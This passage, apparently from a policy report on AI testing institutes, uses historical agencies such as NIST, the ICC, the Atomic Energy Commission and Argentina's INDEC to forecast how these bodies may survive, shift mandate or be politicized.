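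The differences between types of organization are more useful. Technical and scientific organizations were significantly less likely to die than others, while security organizations died more often than average. Broad purposes and worldwide membership also went with longer life. The network's move from "safety" to "measurement" therefore looks like a decent survival strategy. However, the network may not belong in this class, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni requires a permanent headquarters or secretariat and a regular budget, and the network has a coordinating member instead.

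There is little evidence for nonprofit evaluators such as METR. Glor (2013) compared death rates across populations of organizations, using the 21 studies that passed two rounds of screening. Contrary to expectation, the public sector had the highest average death rate, driven by the American federal government, and private companies had the next highest. Nonprofits therefore seem to last longest, but probably few of them depended as heavily as these evaluators do on a handful of companies for access to what they study.

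### Why survival is often the wrong target

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organizations since 1950 by how active they were. About 52 percent were alive and working, 10 percent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 percent were "zombies" that still existed but did little. About four in ten of the surviving organizations were therefore zombies. Organizations were more likely to stay active if their staff could attract talent and make policy with some autonomy.

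American agencies may differ. Carpenter and Lewis studied only legal termination, partly because they thought it rare for an agency to be dead in all but name. They also thought deep budget cuts often came before formal closure, but they did not count the agencies that were dead in all but name. If Gray's proportion held for AI bodies, a 35 percent chance of surviving would mean only about a 20 percent chance of surviving and still being active. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because it mixes two very different kinds of organization.

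Gray also notes that some organizations abandon their founding purpose and continue under other mandates. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray distinguishes this kind of change from life, stagnation and decline, and judges each organization by comparing its meetings and activities with those in its past. A forecaster could do the same for a testing institute by comparing the number of models it evaluates each year with the number in its first full year.

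The reverse error, treating an institution's closure as the end of its work, is also common. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that when technical organizations close, others with similar mandates often replace them. If Congress moved AI testing to a stronger agency and shut the present center, a survival forecast would count this as a death, even though the public would have gained.

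Data on changes of mandate are scarce. The best source here is the study by Boin and colleagues, who used the government manual to count the purposes each agency added or removed every year. They defined a major change as two or more additions or removals in one year. They found 153 major changes and report an average of one per agency every 20 years. If changes came at random, an agency would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one major change in 20 years at that rate. Dividing the 153 changes by all 4,885 agency-years gives a lower rate, 3.1 percent a year, and a 20-year chance of about 47 percent.

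Changes were concentrated in some agencies. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission in the manual, while thirteen did so at least 20 times, so the typical agency was steadier than either percentage suggests. The data also rely on the agencies' own descriptions, and a change counted as major could be just two trivial edits. They do not show whether a mandate was widened, narrowed or replaced, so a forecaster who uses the mandate code has to build that record case by case.

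In the same study, agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress legislated about them had more than seven times the usual hazard of termination, while those that changed it in the two years after seemed safer than average. Boin and colleagues conclude that agencies do better to wait for legislation before changing their mission. The pattern could also arise because agencies already in trouble change their missions to try to save themselves. In either case, an institution that changes its own mission shortly before new legislation deserves a closer look.

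### Using analogies with some discipline

None of these datasets records who controls access, the feature that most distinguishes AI testers. Forecasters have to rely on individual cases for that, and people without guidance tend to think of one vivid example and predict the same outcome.

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a remedy called *structured analogies* and published a test of it in 2007. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the present one, rates how similar each is, and notes which possible outcome it matches. An administrator, rather than the expert, then turns the ratings into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

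The test used eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a takeover bid, and asked participants which of several decisions the parties had made. Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, barely better than the 28 percent expected from guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. Letting experts work together did not improve accuracy.

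This is encouraging, but eight conflicts is a small test, and the method was still wrong more often than not. The 60 percent figure also comes from a minority who may simply have known more. Most importantly, the conflicts involved a few parties making a decision fairly soon, whereas a forecast for an AI institute covers many decisions over decades. The test is therefore better evidence for using the procedure than for expecting any particular accuracy from long forecasts.

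To forecast how an AI body will drift, it would make sense to have experts independently rate each historical case's similarity to it in legal basis, funding, access and controversy, and to have someone else look up what happened in those cases. Experts who already know the outcomes will find it hard to rate similarity fairly, so obscure cases are especially valuable.

### The objection that AI has no precedent

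Some people will reject historical comparisons because no earlier agency examined a technology that changes every few months and that a few companies keep on their own computers. The studies give this objection some support. Lewis's finding about hostile presidents had no counterpart in Britain's arm's-length bodies, and a pattern that doesn't hold for ordinary agencies in both countries may not hold for AI institutions either.

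The link between legal form and survival held in both countries, with better-protected bodies facing roughly half the hazard of others. These comparisons apply to AI institutions unless the new features of AI change why governments close, rename or neglect institutions. A new minister's wish to undo a predecessor's project has little to do with the technology. But a testing body that loses access to AI models could become useless within a year while its legal position stays the same. The objection that AI is too new for historical comparison is strong on this point, so the forecast for access should have a wide range.

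The objection also leaves the forecaster with unaided judgment, which did little better than guessing in Green and Armstrong's test. A forecaster who thinks AI is special can still adjust the base rate and state the direction and size of the adjustment. For example, a forecaster might argue that AI's importance will make the American center too valuable to close, and that this halves its yearly risk. Its chance of surviving 20 years would then rise from about 35 percent to about 60 percent, and others could dispute the halving.

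## How mandates widen or are replaced

An institution can survive for decades and end up with a different job. In the study by Boin and colleagues, American agencies had roughly an even chance of at least one major change of mission in 20 years. That average does little to predict which agencies will change, or when. Four American cases help more, though people remember them because the mandates changed, so they are good evidence of how mandates change but not of how often.

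### How tasks pile up

Mission creep can begin with a small favor. Suppose an AI institute has 100 testers, and developers release new models in bursts. In a quiet spring, 20 testers have little to do, so when the health ministry asks for help choosing a diagnostic system, the institute assigns them to it. By autumn the ministry relies on their advice and sends a new question every week. Then three new models arrive at once, and the institute has only 80 testers for them. It could recall the other 20, but the ministry would complain immediately, and nobody would notice if a test were skipped.

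Directors also have good reasons to accept extra work. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, argued that an agency stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. When the original supporters lose interest, the agency has to find others. A director who takes on extra work to win allies may be trying to protect the original work.

Politicians often face a problem that no existing agency is responsible for. Giving it to a respected technical body is quicker than creating a new one, so bodies with good reputations gain tasks.

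Finally, a body can lose its original purpose by achieving it or by plainly failing. Its staff, buildings and donors remain, and somebody will look for a new use for them.

### Measurement, then competitiveness

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 as a measurement laboratory. Measurement was still its main work in the 1980s, despite several reorganizations and a political fight in 1953 over a battery additive. Worry in Washington about foreign competition then changed its mandate. Johnson (1990), in *New Program and Directions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, describes the complaint that other countries were turning American ideas into products faster than American companies.

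In August 1988 the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act renamed the bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and gave it four new programs. One set up regional centers to bring automated manufacturing to smaller firms, beginning in Ohio, New York and South Carolina. Another helped companies pay to develop new technology. The other two supported the states' own technology programs. NIST's centennial history calls this the most dramatic redirection the laboratory had gone through.

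The wording of the law illustrates how the mandate changed. The traditional job was "providing" measurements and calibrations. The new duties, which the National Academies reproduce, were to "assist" companies' initiatives, "advance" promising research projects and "promote" the sharing of risks.

The old work survived, and Congress named it in the same sentence as the new purpose. The two didn't conflict much, since manufacturers that want better products also want accurate calibration. The 1988 change is therefore coded as "widened", 87 years after the original mandate. Congress ended the technology-funding program in 2007, but the manufacturing centers continued.

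This history also makes the American AI center's 2025 mission a little less surprising. The center became industry's main contact in government, and its host had already been required to help industry for 37 years.

### Railroads, then trucks

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after the Supreme Court had struck down state attempts to control railroad rates. Farmers and merchants wanted protection from high and unequal charges. The railroads and the courts kept the commission weak for two decades, until a 1906 law let it set maximum rates and extended its authority to pipelines, express companies and sleeping cars.

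Huntington dates the Interstate Commerce Commission's turn toward the railroads to the years after the First World War. The commission had ended the worst abuses, so shippers followed its work less closely, and the railroads had decided that they could tolerate regulation. In 1920 Congress told the commission to set rates that would give the railroads as a group a fair return. After that, the commission relied increasingly on the railroads for political support.

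The railroads now faced competition from trucks. In 1932 the commission acknowledged "substantially no demand" for protecting shippers from truckers' prices. Demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted *minimum* rates so that truckers couldn't undercut them. The commission endorsed truck regulation anyway. Most truckers, the farm organizations and many industrial shippers opposed it, and the truckers' association gave in only after the commission promised a separate bureau for trucking. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935, and the commission then gradually stripped the bureau of its responsibilities. The commission gained control over barges in 1940.

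For example, the commission often let railroads set a competitive rate at the extra cost of carrying a load, but made truckers include a share of their fixed costs. If, hypothetically, a load cost either carrier $10 in fuel and wages plus a $6 share of fixed costs, the railroad could charge $10 and the trucker had to charge $16.

The Interstate Commerce Commission was set up in 1887 to protect shippers from railroads, but by 1940 it was protecting railroads from competitors. A coder comparing its legal tasks in those two years would correctly record that its mandate had widened, but would miss this bigger change.

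Huntington called the decline of the Interstate Commerce Commission *marasmus*, a wasting disease. Its staff fell from about 2,280 in 1947 to 2,160 in 1950, while its budget barely grew. The Supreme Court sided with the commission in about 93 percent of cases in the late 1930s, but in 74 percent in the late 1940s. Truckers, barge operators and farm groups distrusted it. Huntington wanted to abolish it as an independent agency and put three smaller commissions, for rail, water and road, inside the Commerce Department.

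In *The ICC Re-examined*, a 1953 exchange in the same law journal, Huntington answered two critics. C. Dickerman Williams, a former general counsel of the Commerce Department, doubted that the move would solve the problem, because that department already promoted shipping and aviation and could come to favor railroads just as much. Charles Morgan, an analyst at the commission, argued that nobody can call a rate increase a favor to railroads without examining the reasons for it, since refusing one might leave shippers with worse service. Morgan also listed decisions the railroads had hated.

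Huntington replied that the article described who benefited from the commission's decisions, not whether they were wise. That is hard to reconcile with the article's closing recommendation to abolish the commission. Still, Morgan's exceptions don't outweigh the evidence of railroad support. In 1950, after hearings that railroad witnesses had dominated, the Senate voted 66 to 13 against a plan to put the commission's administration under a chairman picked by the president. Within days it let nearly identical plans for two other commissions go ahead.

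Huntington was right in 1952 that the Interstate Commerce Commission was declining, but it lasted another 43 years. He had allowed that railroad support might sustain it for a while. Congress moved its safety work to the new Transportation Department in the 1960s, loosened control of rail and truck rates in 1980, and abolished the commission in 1995. A forecast of closure within ten years, based on the symptoms seen in 1952, would have been badly wrong.

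### Promoting and policing nuclear power

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mostly for weapons. Fear that Britain and the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian nuclear power led to a 1954 law that opened the field to private companies and told the commission both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), published by the commission's successor, calls the three jobs of weapons work, promotion and safety "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

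In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, and they refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not harm the public.

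Walker credits the commission's early rules with careful use of the science of the day and doesn't accuse it of ignoring safety. The explanation is that a reactor under construction was visible progress, whereas an open safety question was abstract, and officials could assume that somebody would answer it later. This seems to me the most transferable lesson of the four cases, because an AI body with a duty to promote the industry would also be weighing launches and investments it could count against accidents that mostly hadn't happened.

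Congress considered separating the two jobs almost at once. After the breeder dispute, committee staff looked at creating a separate regulator and advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff one. Congress instead required public hearings and publication of the experts' reports, in a 1957 law that also gave reactor owners up to $500 million in government accident cover. Anyone who proposes splitting an AI institute today will meet the same objection about scarce experts.

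By the late 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission was diverting money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder program. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out of a model reactor without reaching the core. The model differed a good deal from a real plant, so the tests were far from conclusive. But the commission tried to keep them quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and lost a lot of credibility when the news came out.

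Critics compared the double mandate, which lasted twenty years, to a fox guarding a henhouse. The final push for a split came after the 1973 oil embargo, when President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would license nuclear plants faster. People who wanted a stricter regulator and people who wanted a faster one could therefore both vote for the split. President Ford signed it into law in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency opened in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

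The regulator's mandate was now narrower, which served its public purpose better because promotional goals could no longer override its safety judgments so easily. The change did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

### After the polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By 1954 the foundation's March of Dimes campaign was bringing it nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*. Polio was a smaller threat than tuberculosis, cancer or heart disease, so the foundation's share of donations was already out of proportion to the disease. It paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine research, and its volunteers helped run the field trials, which showed in April 1955 that the vaccine worked.

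Polio was now disappearing, but the foundation still had a national network of volunteers. David Sills studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957), which Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recommends for raising the question of what happens to volunteers' energy once the job is done. The usual answer is what sociologists call *goal succession*, in which the organization keeps its people and finds them another goal. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects. It took the name March of Dimes in 1979 and later ran a $75 million campaign against premature birth, described in Infection Control Today's *Polio Victory Remembered on 50th Anniversary of Salk Vaccine Field Trials*.

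The charity's mandate is coded as "replaced", and the change took three years. Few people would call this a loss. It was quick partly because a charity's leaders can choose a new purpose without asking a legislature. Leaders of a nonprofit AI evaluator can do the same, so a forecast for METR should allow for a faster change of purpose than one for the EU AI Office.

### Aging or reputation

One broad explanation for how agencies develop is that they go through a life cycle, as the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In *gestation*, reformers struggle for years to get a law passed. In *youth*, the new agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the industry outmatches it. In *maturity*, the public stops paying attention, and the agency starts to see problems as the industry does. In *old age*, it is passive and mainly protects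 the status quo, until a scandal or crisis forces a change.

Weingast (1978) compared this life-cycle model with the budgets that Congress gave several agencies and found that groups other than the regulated producers had an influence the model could not explain. Weingast called the results tentative but thought they ruled the model out. Another weakness is that the early stages have had little study, according to *After "the regulatory moment" in comparative regulatory studies*. Every AI institute is still in one of those stages.

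*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2020, first published in 2001) examines why the Post Office and the Agriculture Department were creating their own policies by the early twentieth century while the Interior Department was not. It argues that middle-level officials in the first two departments built a reputation among very different groups for doing something useful that nobody else could do, which made them hard for politicians to ignore. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) summarizes the book's examples, which include parcel post and the food and drug law. Bureau chiefs developed these programs, often despite indifference or opposition in Congress.

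Samuel Kernell disputed this account, arguing that members of Congress did more than postal officials to bring about free rural mail delivery. Carpenter (2001) replied in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*. *Reputation-Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* raises a different worry, that a strong reputation weakens politicians' ability and motivation to oversee an agency.

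The Interstate Commerce Commission fits Bernstein's life cycle well, with weak early years, a comfortable 1920s and a slow decline. But it was the oldest and best-known commission of the kind Bernstein was writing about, so it is hardly an independent test. The Atomic Energy Commission fits badly, and its history is closer to the cycle in reverse. It had a promotional outlook from the start of its regulatory work, before there was much of an industry to capture it, and by 1971 its new chairman was telling nuclear executives not to expect it to fight their battles.

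The Bureau of Standards partly fits Carpenter's account. Its technical reputation probably made it an attractive home for the new programs, but Congress designed them, not the agency's own officials as in Carpenter's cases. The March of Dimes fits better, though it was never a government agency, because its name was valuable enough to carry over to a new cause.

Someone applying Bernstein's theory to AI institutes will watch for when the public loses interest. Under Carpenter's theory, the number of independent groups that admire an institute matters more, and an institute with several is expected to propose its own new tasks. The British institute looks more like Carpenter's agencies because its testing toolkit is widely used and it has a link to the prime minister, although its support may depend too much on one politician.

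### Triggers and early signs

| Sign | Past case | What it might look like at an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| New verbs in the mission statement | "Assist" and "promote" join "provide" in NIST's 1988 law | "Accelerate" or "champion" appears beside "test" |
| A new funding line | Money for companies' technology projects at NIST | A budget for AI adoption grows while the testing budget stays flat |
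| Promotion beside safety | The 1954 nuclear law | The team that tests a company's model also helps sell it abroad |
| Requests for standards or buying advice | NIST's new services for states and small firms | Ministries ask which chatbot to buy |
| An industry wants its rivals regulated | Railroads and the 1935 trucking law | Large developers ask for tougher tests of free, downloadable models |
| The first purpose fades | The polio vaccine | Every new model gets top marks, and testers need other work |

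Some of these signs are already present. The American center's 2025 task list includes defending American companies against foreign rules, the British institute is working on standards for the G20, and the EU AI Office has had promotional duties since it opened.

Of the functions an institution might add, I worry most about promotion, because the AEC's safety work suffered from it for two decades. Standards work is a much weaker signal, since it often uses the same knowledge as testing. In 1988 NIST gained new verbs in its mandate, a new funding line and new advisory services while keeping its measurement work, so any of those three signs should raise the probability of "widened" a good deal and of "replaced" only a little.

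A forecaster can check whether a new task is displacing the main one by tracking the share of technical staff who still work on it. In the earlier illustration, that share fell from 100 to 80 percent. A share below half for two years in a row would be a reasonable warning sign, though the threshold is an assumption. The forecaster can also record who asked for each new task. If the companies that the body tests asked for it, as the railroads did, the new task is more likely to change how the body does its old one.

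### The case for widening

A body that refuses every new task can also fail. In the 1960s people became concerned that warm water from power plants was harming fish. The Atomic Energy Commission said it had legal authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. It also opposed bills to extend its authority unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same rules, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Walker thinks the dispute was vital in turning environmentalists from ambivalence about nuclear power to outright opposition. In 1971 a federal court also rebuked the commission for reading a new environmental law too narrowly.

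The railroad commission had the opposite problem. Its legal reach sensibly expanded as freight moved to the roads, but its outlook stayed centered on railroads, so truckers and barge operators came to see it as an agency that served their competitors.

AI institutes' mandates could become outdated even faster. Suppose a law required an institute to test models before public release. A developer might use a much stronger model internally for months, to write software or design its successor, and the institute would have no duty to examine it. Or the law might cover only individual models when the danger came from hundreds of agents working together. In either case, the institute would need a wider mandate to keep doing its original job.

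The important distinction is between widening a mandate to follow a hazard to a new place, such as testing models that companies use only internally, and adding an interest that conflicts with finding the hazard, such as helping to export models. Legislators could allow for the first kind by defining the job by the danger instead of the product, but loose wording also makes it easier for a later minister to reinterpret the job, as Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts. A law would leave less room for that if it defined the danger broadly, named testing as the main task and barred the institute from promoting the industry.

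## How governments take control of staff and findings

A government can decide what the public hears from an institution without changing its mandate, by controlling who works there or what they may publish. Institutions that measure things are especially exposed to this kind of politicization because accurate measurements can embarrass whoever is in office. The best precedents for an AI testing institute are therefore laboratories and statistics offices.

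### The levers

The most obvious way for a government to control an institution is to appoint and remove its head. Hanretty and Koop found that governments more often decline to renew a head's term than dismiss the head. A government can also leave an acting head in place for a long time. An acting head has no fixed term to rely on and may want the permanent job, and so has reason to avoid displeasing the government.

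Changes to *reporting lines* are less visible. A testing institute's director might stop reporting to the chief scientist and start reporting to a minister's political adviser. The statute and budget stay the same, but the adviser now hears about a bad result while it is still a draft and can suggest another round of tests. The American AI center's informal link to a White House office, which ABC News described in November, is a change of this kind.

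An official who *reviews publications* can usually keep a report from affecting a decision by holding it until afterward, without falsifying anything. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) has a notice that only the Commerce Department may release it. The notice may have been ordinary practice, but the Commerce Secretary was then trying to remove the bureau's director over tests of a battery additive.

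*Budget threats* work best when they don't have to be carried out. If a committee chair tells a director that next year's money depends on more "balance", and the director complies, the accounts will show nothing unusual. A forecaster may learn of the threat only from a leaked letter, or by noticing that the institution has dropped a subject.

*Job classification* determines how easily managers can fire the staff below the director. Under American civil service law, managers need a stated reason to fire most career employees. The Trump administration wants to weaken those protections for an estimated 50,000 people, mostly career employees who work on policy, by moving them into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fears that the category will reach statistical agencies (quoted in Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider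 Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Like people who test AI models, the staff of those agencies produce results that affect policy but don't make policy themselves.

Finally, a government can *fill posts with loyalists*, usually after using another method to create vacancies. This is probably the hardest step to reverse, because the new managers choose the next recruits.

### Why politicians use them

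The political scientist Terry Moe gave an influential explanation of why presidents politicize agencies in *The Politicized Presidency* (1985). Voters hold presidents responsible for nearly everything the government does, but presidents inherit agencies that earlier Congresses designed and career officials run. Presidents therefore value "responsive competence", Moe's term for skilled officials who do what the president needs, over neutral expertise. To get it, they move decisions into the White House and put loyal people into the agencies. Moe expected presidents of either party to do this because the office itself creates the pressure.

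In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Moe argued that groups that win the fight to create an agency know they may lose a later election, so they try to protect it with detailed rules and secure posts. Their opponents often have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for ways to control or weaken the agency later. The British and American AI institutes mostly avoided this fight, so a later government has few protections to remove before it can take control of their staff and findings.

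David Lewis found in *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008) that presidents tend to add appointees to agencies whose views differ from their own, but hold back where the work is so complex that appointees would do obvious damage. Patronage jobs, which go to campaign workers and donors, are instead more common in agencies the president already agrees with. By this account, the difficulty of AI testing gives an institute some protection, though it probably protects the testers more than the director, since a government can put a loyal director in charge of a competent staff.

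### A battery additive, 1953

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder for reviving worn car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had condemned battery additives in general in 1925, and AD-X2 was a familiar mixture of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate. Martin (2025), a historian of science, recounts in *Physics Today* that the bureau tested it repeatedly, once together with Ritchie, and found no effect. Its staff suspected that customers' batteries improved because customers followed the instructions to clean the terminals, top up the fluid and charge slowly. In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

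Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the postmaster general to suspend the order. In late March one of his assistant secretaries asked Allen Astin, the bureau's director, to resign. Weeks, who had never met Astin, complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place" and said that the bureau was his responsibility as long as he held office. The directorship was already a political target. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, had resigned in 1951 under attack from the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which, according to NIST, objected to his opposition to nuclear weapons.

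Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, discussed a response by telephone on the day the news broke, and several scientific societies coordinated theirs through April and May. Scores of the bureau's technical staff threatened to resign. History Today's *AD-X2* reports that staff found two dozen carnations at the bureau's gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions. Members of the visiting committee that Congress had set up to oversee the bureau had been unsure about Astin. They at first considered using the affair to install someone they liked better, but ended up defending him.

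On April 17 Weeks agreed to let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the bureau's work. In October the academy's reports vindicated the tests. Weeks kept Astin on and, according to Time, now called him "a member of my team". Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

The bureau had less success defending its finding on the battery additive. At Senate hearings in June, Republican members refused to believe that so many hardheaded businessmen had been fooled. Astin explained that laboratory tests detect real effects more reliably than field tests, but he could not say why customers kept buying the powder, because that would have required market research. The committee declared the question unresolved, and the Post Office cited that view when it dropped its fraud order. A forecaster should therefore ask separately whether an institution will keep its director and whether anyone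 will act on its findings.

### Argentina's inflation figures, from 2007

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, had a strong reputation. In 1979, under a military dictatorship, an economy minister tried to disguise inflation with a separate price index that left out meat, but according to Quartz, INDEC kept publishing the ordinary figures.

In 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, began pressing INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, for access to its confidential data. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, said that he also tried to get her to leave out decimal points, according to MercoPress (2012). In January 2007 President Néstor Kirchner's government replaced her with Beatriz Paglieri, an aide to the economy minister. Kirchner said that the change would improve operations and accused critics of being in the pay of political interests. An election was coming,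 the government had put price controls on hundreds of products, and a low official inflation figure reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds.

The official figures soon diverged from outside estimates. The 2007 outside estimate below comes from displaced INDEC experts quoted in MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008), and the later ones from PriceStats, a commercial provider.

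| Period | Official inflation | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8.5% | 22% |
| Annual rate, early 2012 | 9.7% | 24.4% |
| Total from early 2007 to early 2012 | 44% | 137% |

In the last row, goods that cost 100 pesos at the start of 2007 cost 144 pesos by the official figures and 237 pesos in reality, about 65 percent more.

Most of INDEC's technical staff left with Bevacqua, according to El Cronista, and the government replaced them. Private economists published their own estimates, and even public-sector unions used them in pay talks. The government then targeted the economists, and prosecutors brought a criminal case against Bevacqua and a colleague, who faced two to six years in prison until a judge dismissed the case. Amstat News' *Politics and Statistics Collide in Argentina* describes how American statisticians lobbied the State Department on their behalf. The International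 Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013.

INDEC recovered only after a new president took office in December 2015, almost nine years after the takeover. The new government brought Bevacqua back as technical director, but she was out again by mid-February. El Cronista reported that INDEC's director, Jorge Todesca, admitted he had asked her to resign. Beker, an Argentine economist, had argued in a 2012 conference paper that better methods alone would not restore INDEC's credibility and that the displaced staff had to help rebuild it. That may be why her departure caused such alarm.

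A new dispute began in 2026, when the government postponed an updated price index and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, left. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports a consultancy's estimate that inflation since December 2023 would have been 344.3 percent on the new index, 15.5 points above the official figure. Because prices had more than quadrupled, that gap means a price level only about 4 percent higher. Ámbito's *INDEC* (2026) reports that in September a government spokesman conceded that the index needed updating but ruled it out because an election year was approaching. Keeping an old method is far milder than inventing prices, but it can still give the government a more flattering number without firing any statisticians.

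### The American labor statistics chief, 2025

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "RIGGED". According to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. McEntarfer's post had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early.

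Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for a year as acting head. On August 7, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, who had worked there since 2015. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led Trump to fire McEntarfer. Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone manipulated the data in the intervening year, when the bureau reported job losses in some months.

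The published figures seem intact, though the bureau has lost many experienced staff. Heckman (2026), in *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*, reports that Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, has pressed for a hearing on staff losses and empty leadership posts at the statistical agencies.

| | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | INDEC, from 2007 | BLS, from 2025 |
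|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | A product's sales and the bureau's right to judge it | Inflation figures in an election year, pay and bond payments | Jobs figures and the president's economic record |
| Who resisted | Staff, scientific societies, the National Academy | Displaced staff, private economists, foreign statisticians | Economists and some Republican senators |
| What happened to the official | Back in the post within weeks | Out for almost nine years, then briefly back | Not reinstated; an insider took over after a year |
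| What happened to the findings | Scientists upheld them, but the Post Office dropped its case | Officials falsified them for years | No evidence of manipulation |

Politicians could hide AI test results more easily than the findings in these cases. Outsiders caught INDEC by writing down prices in Buenos Aires shops, but they cannot rerun a test on a model that its developer has not released, or on a version without its usual safeguards. If a government suppressed or softened such a result, the first sign might be an incident after release. Nonprofit evaluators with their own access agreements are the nearest equivalent to Argentina's private economists, but their access depends on the developers.

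### What American law still protects

American law used to let Congress protect some agency heads from being fired by the president. President Franklin Roosevelt tried to fire William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed presidents to remove FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members were not simply the president's subordinates. Dozens of other boards and commissions have similar protections.

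Trump's executive order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, increased White House control over independent commissions without firing anyone. It required them to send major regulations to the White House for review and to follow the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law. It also gave the White House budget office a say in their performance standards and spending. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

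In March 2025 Trump also fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. Officials gave no cause beyond a conflict with the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Lower courts ordered Slaughter's reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. The Supreme Court suspended that order, heard the case in December 2025 and decided it on June 29, 2026.

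In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to remove officials who use it. The majority counted the Federal Trade Commission's binding rules, lawsuits and in-house judgments as uses of executive power. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had been creating independent agencies since the railroad commission of 1887, and she predicted "chaos" as courts worked out which other officials the ruling covered.

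The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left Lisa Cook on its board. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads it as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency could hardly claim such a tradition.

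The Court left several other questions open, including those about the Tax Court, ordinary civil servants, and "inferior officers", whom department heads appoint and supervise. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) criticizes the majority for defining executive power so broadly that it casts doubt on the status of officials whose cases it said it was not deciding.

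The ruling changes little for the American AI center, whose director never had any protection from being fired, but it matters much more for proposals to create a stronger body. If Congress set up an AI commission that could write binding rules and sue companies, the president could probably fire its members at will, whatever the statute said. Such a commission would score 0 for appointments, which would limit its total independence score to 8.

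The legal position of a body that only tests models and publishes results is less clear. Before 2026 the Court recognized an exception for expert boards without much executive power, but it has now overruled the precedent that exception came from. Putting the testers under Congress might be safer, because the majority said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, already works for Congress. But companies might be less willing to give unreleased models to congressional staff.

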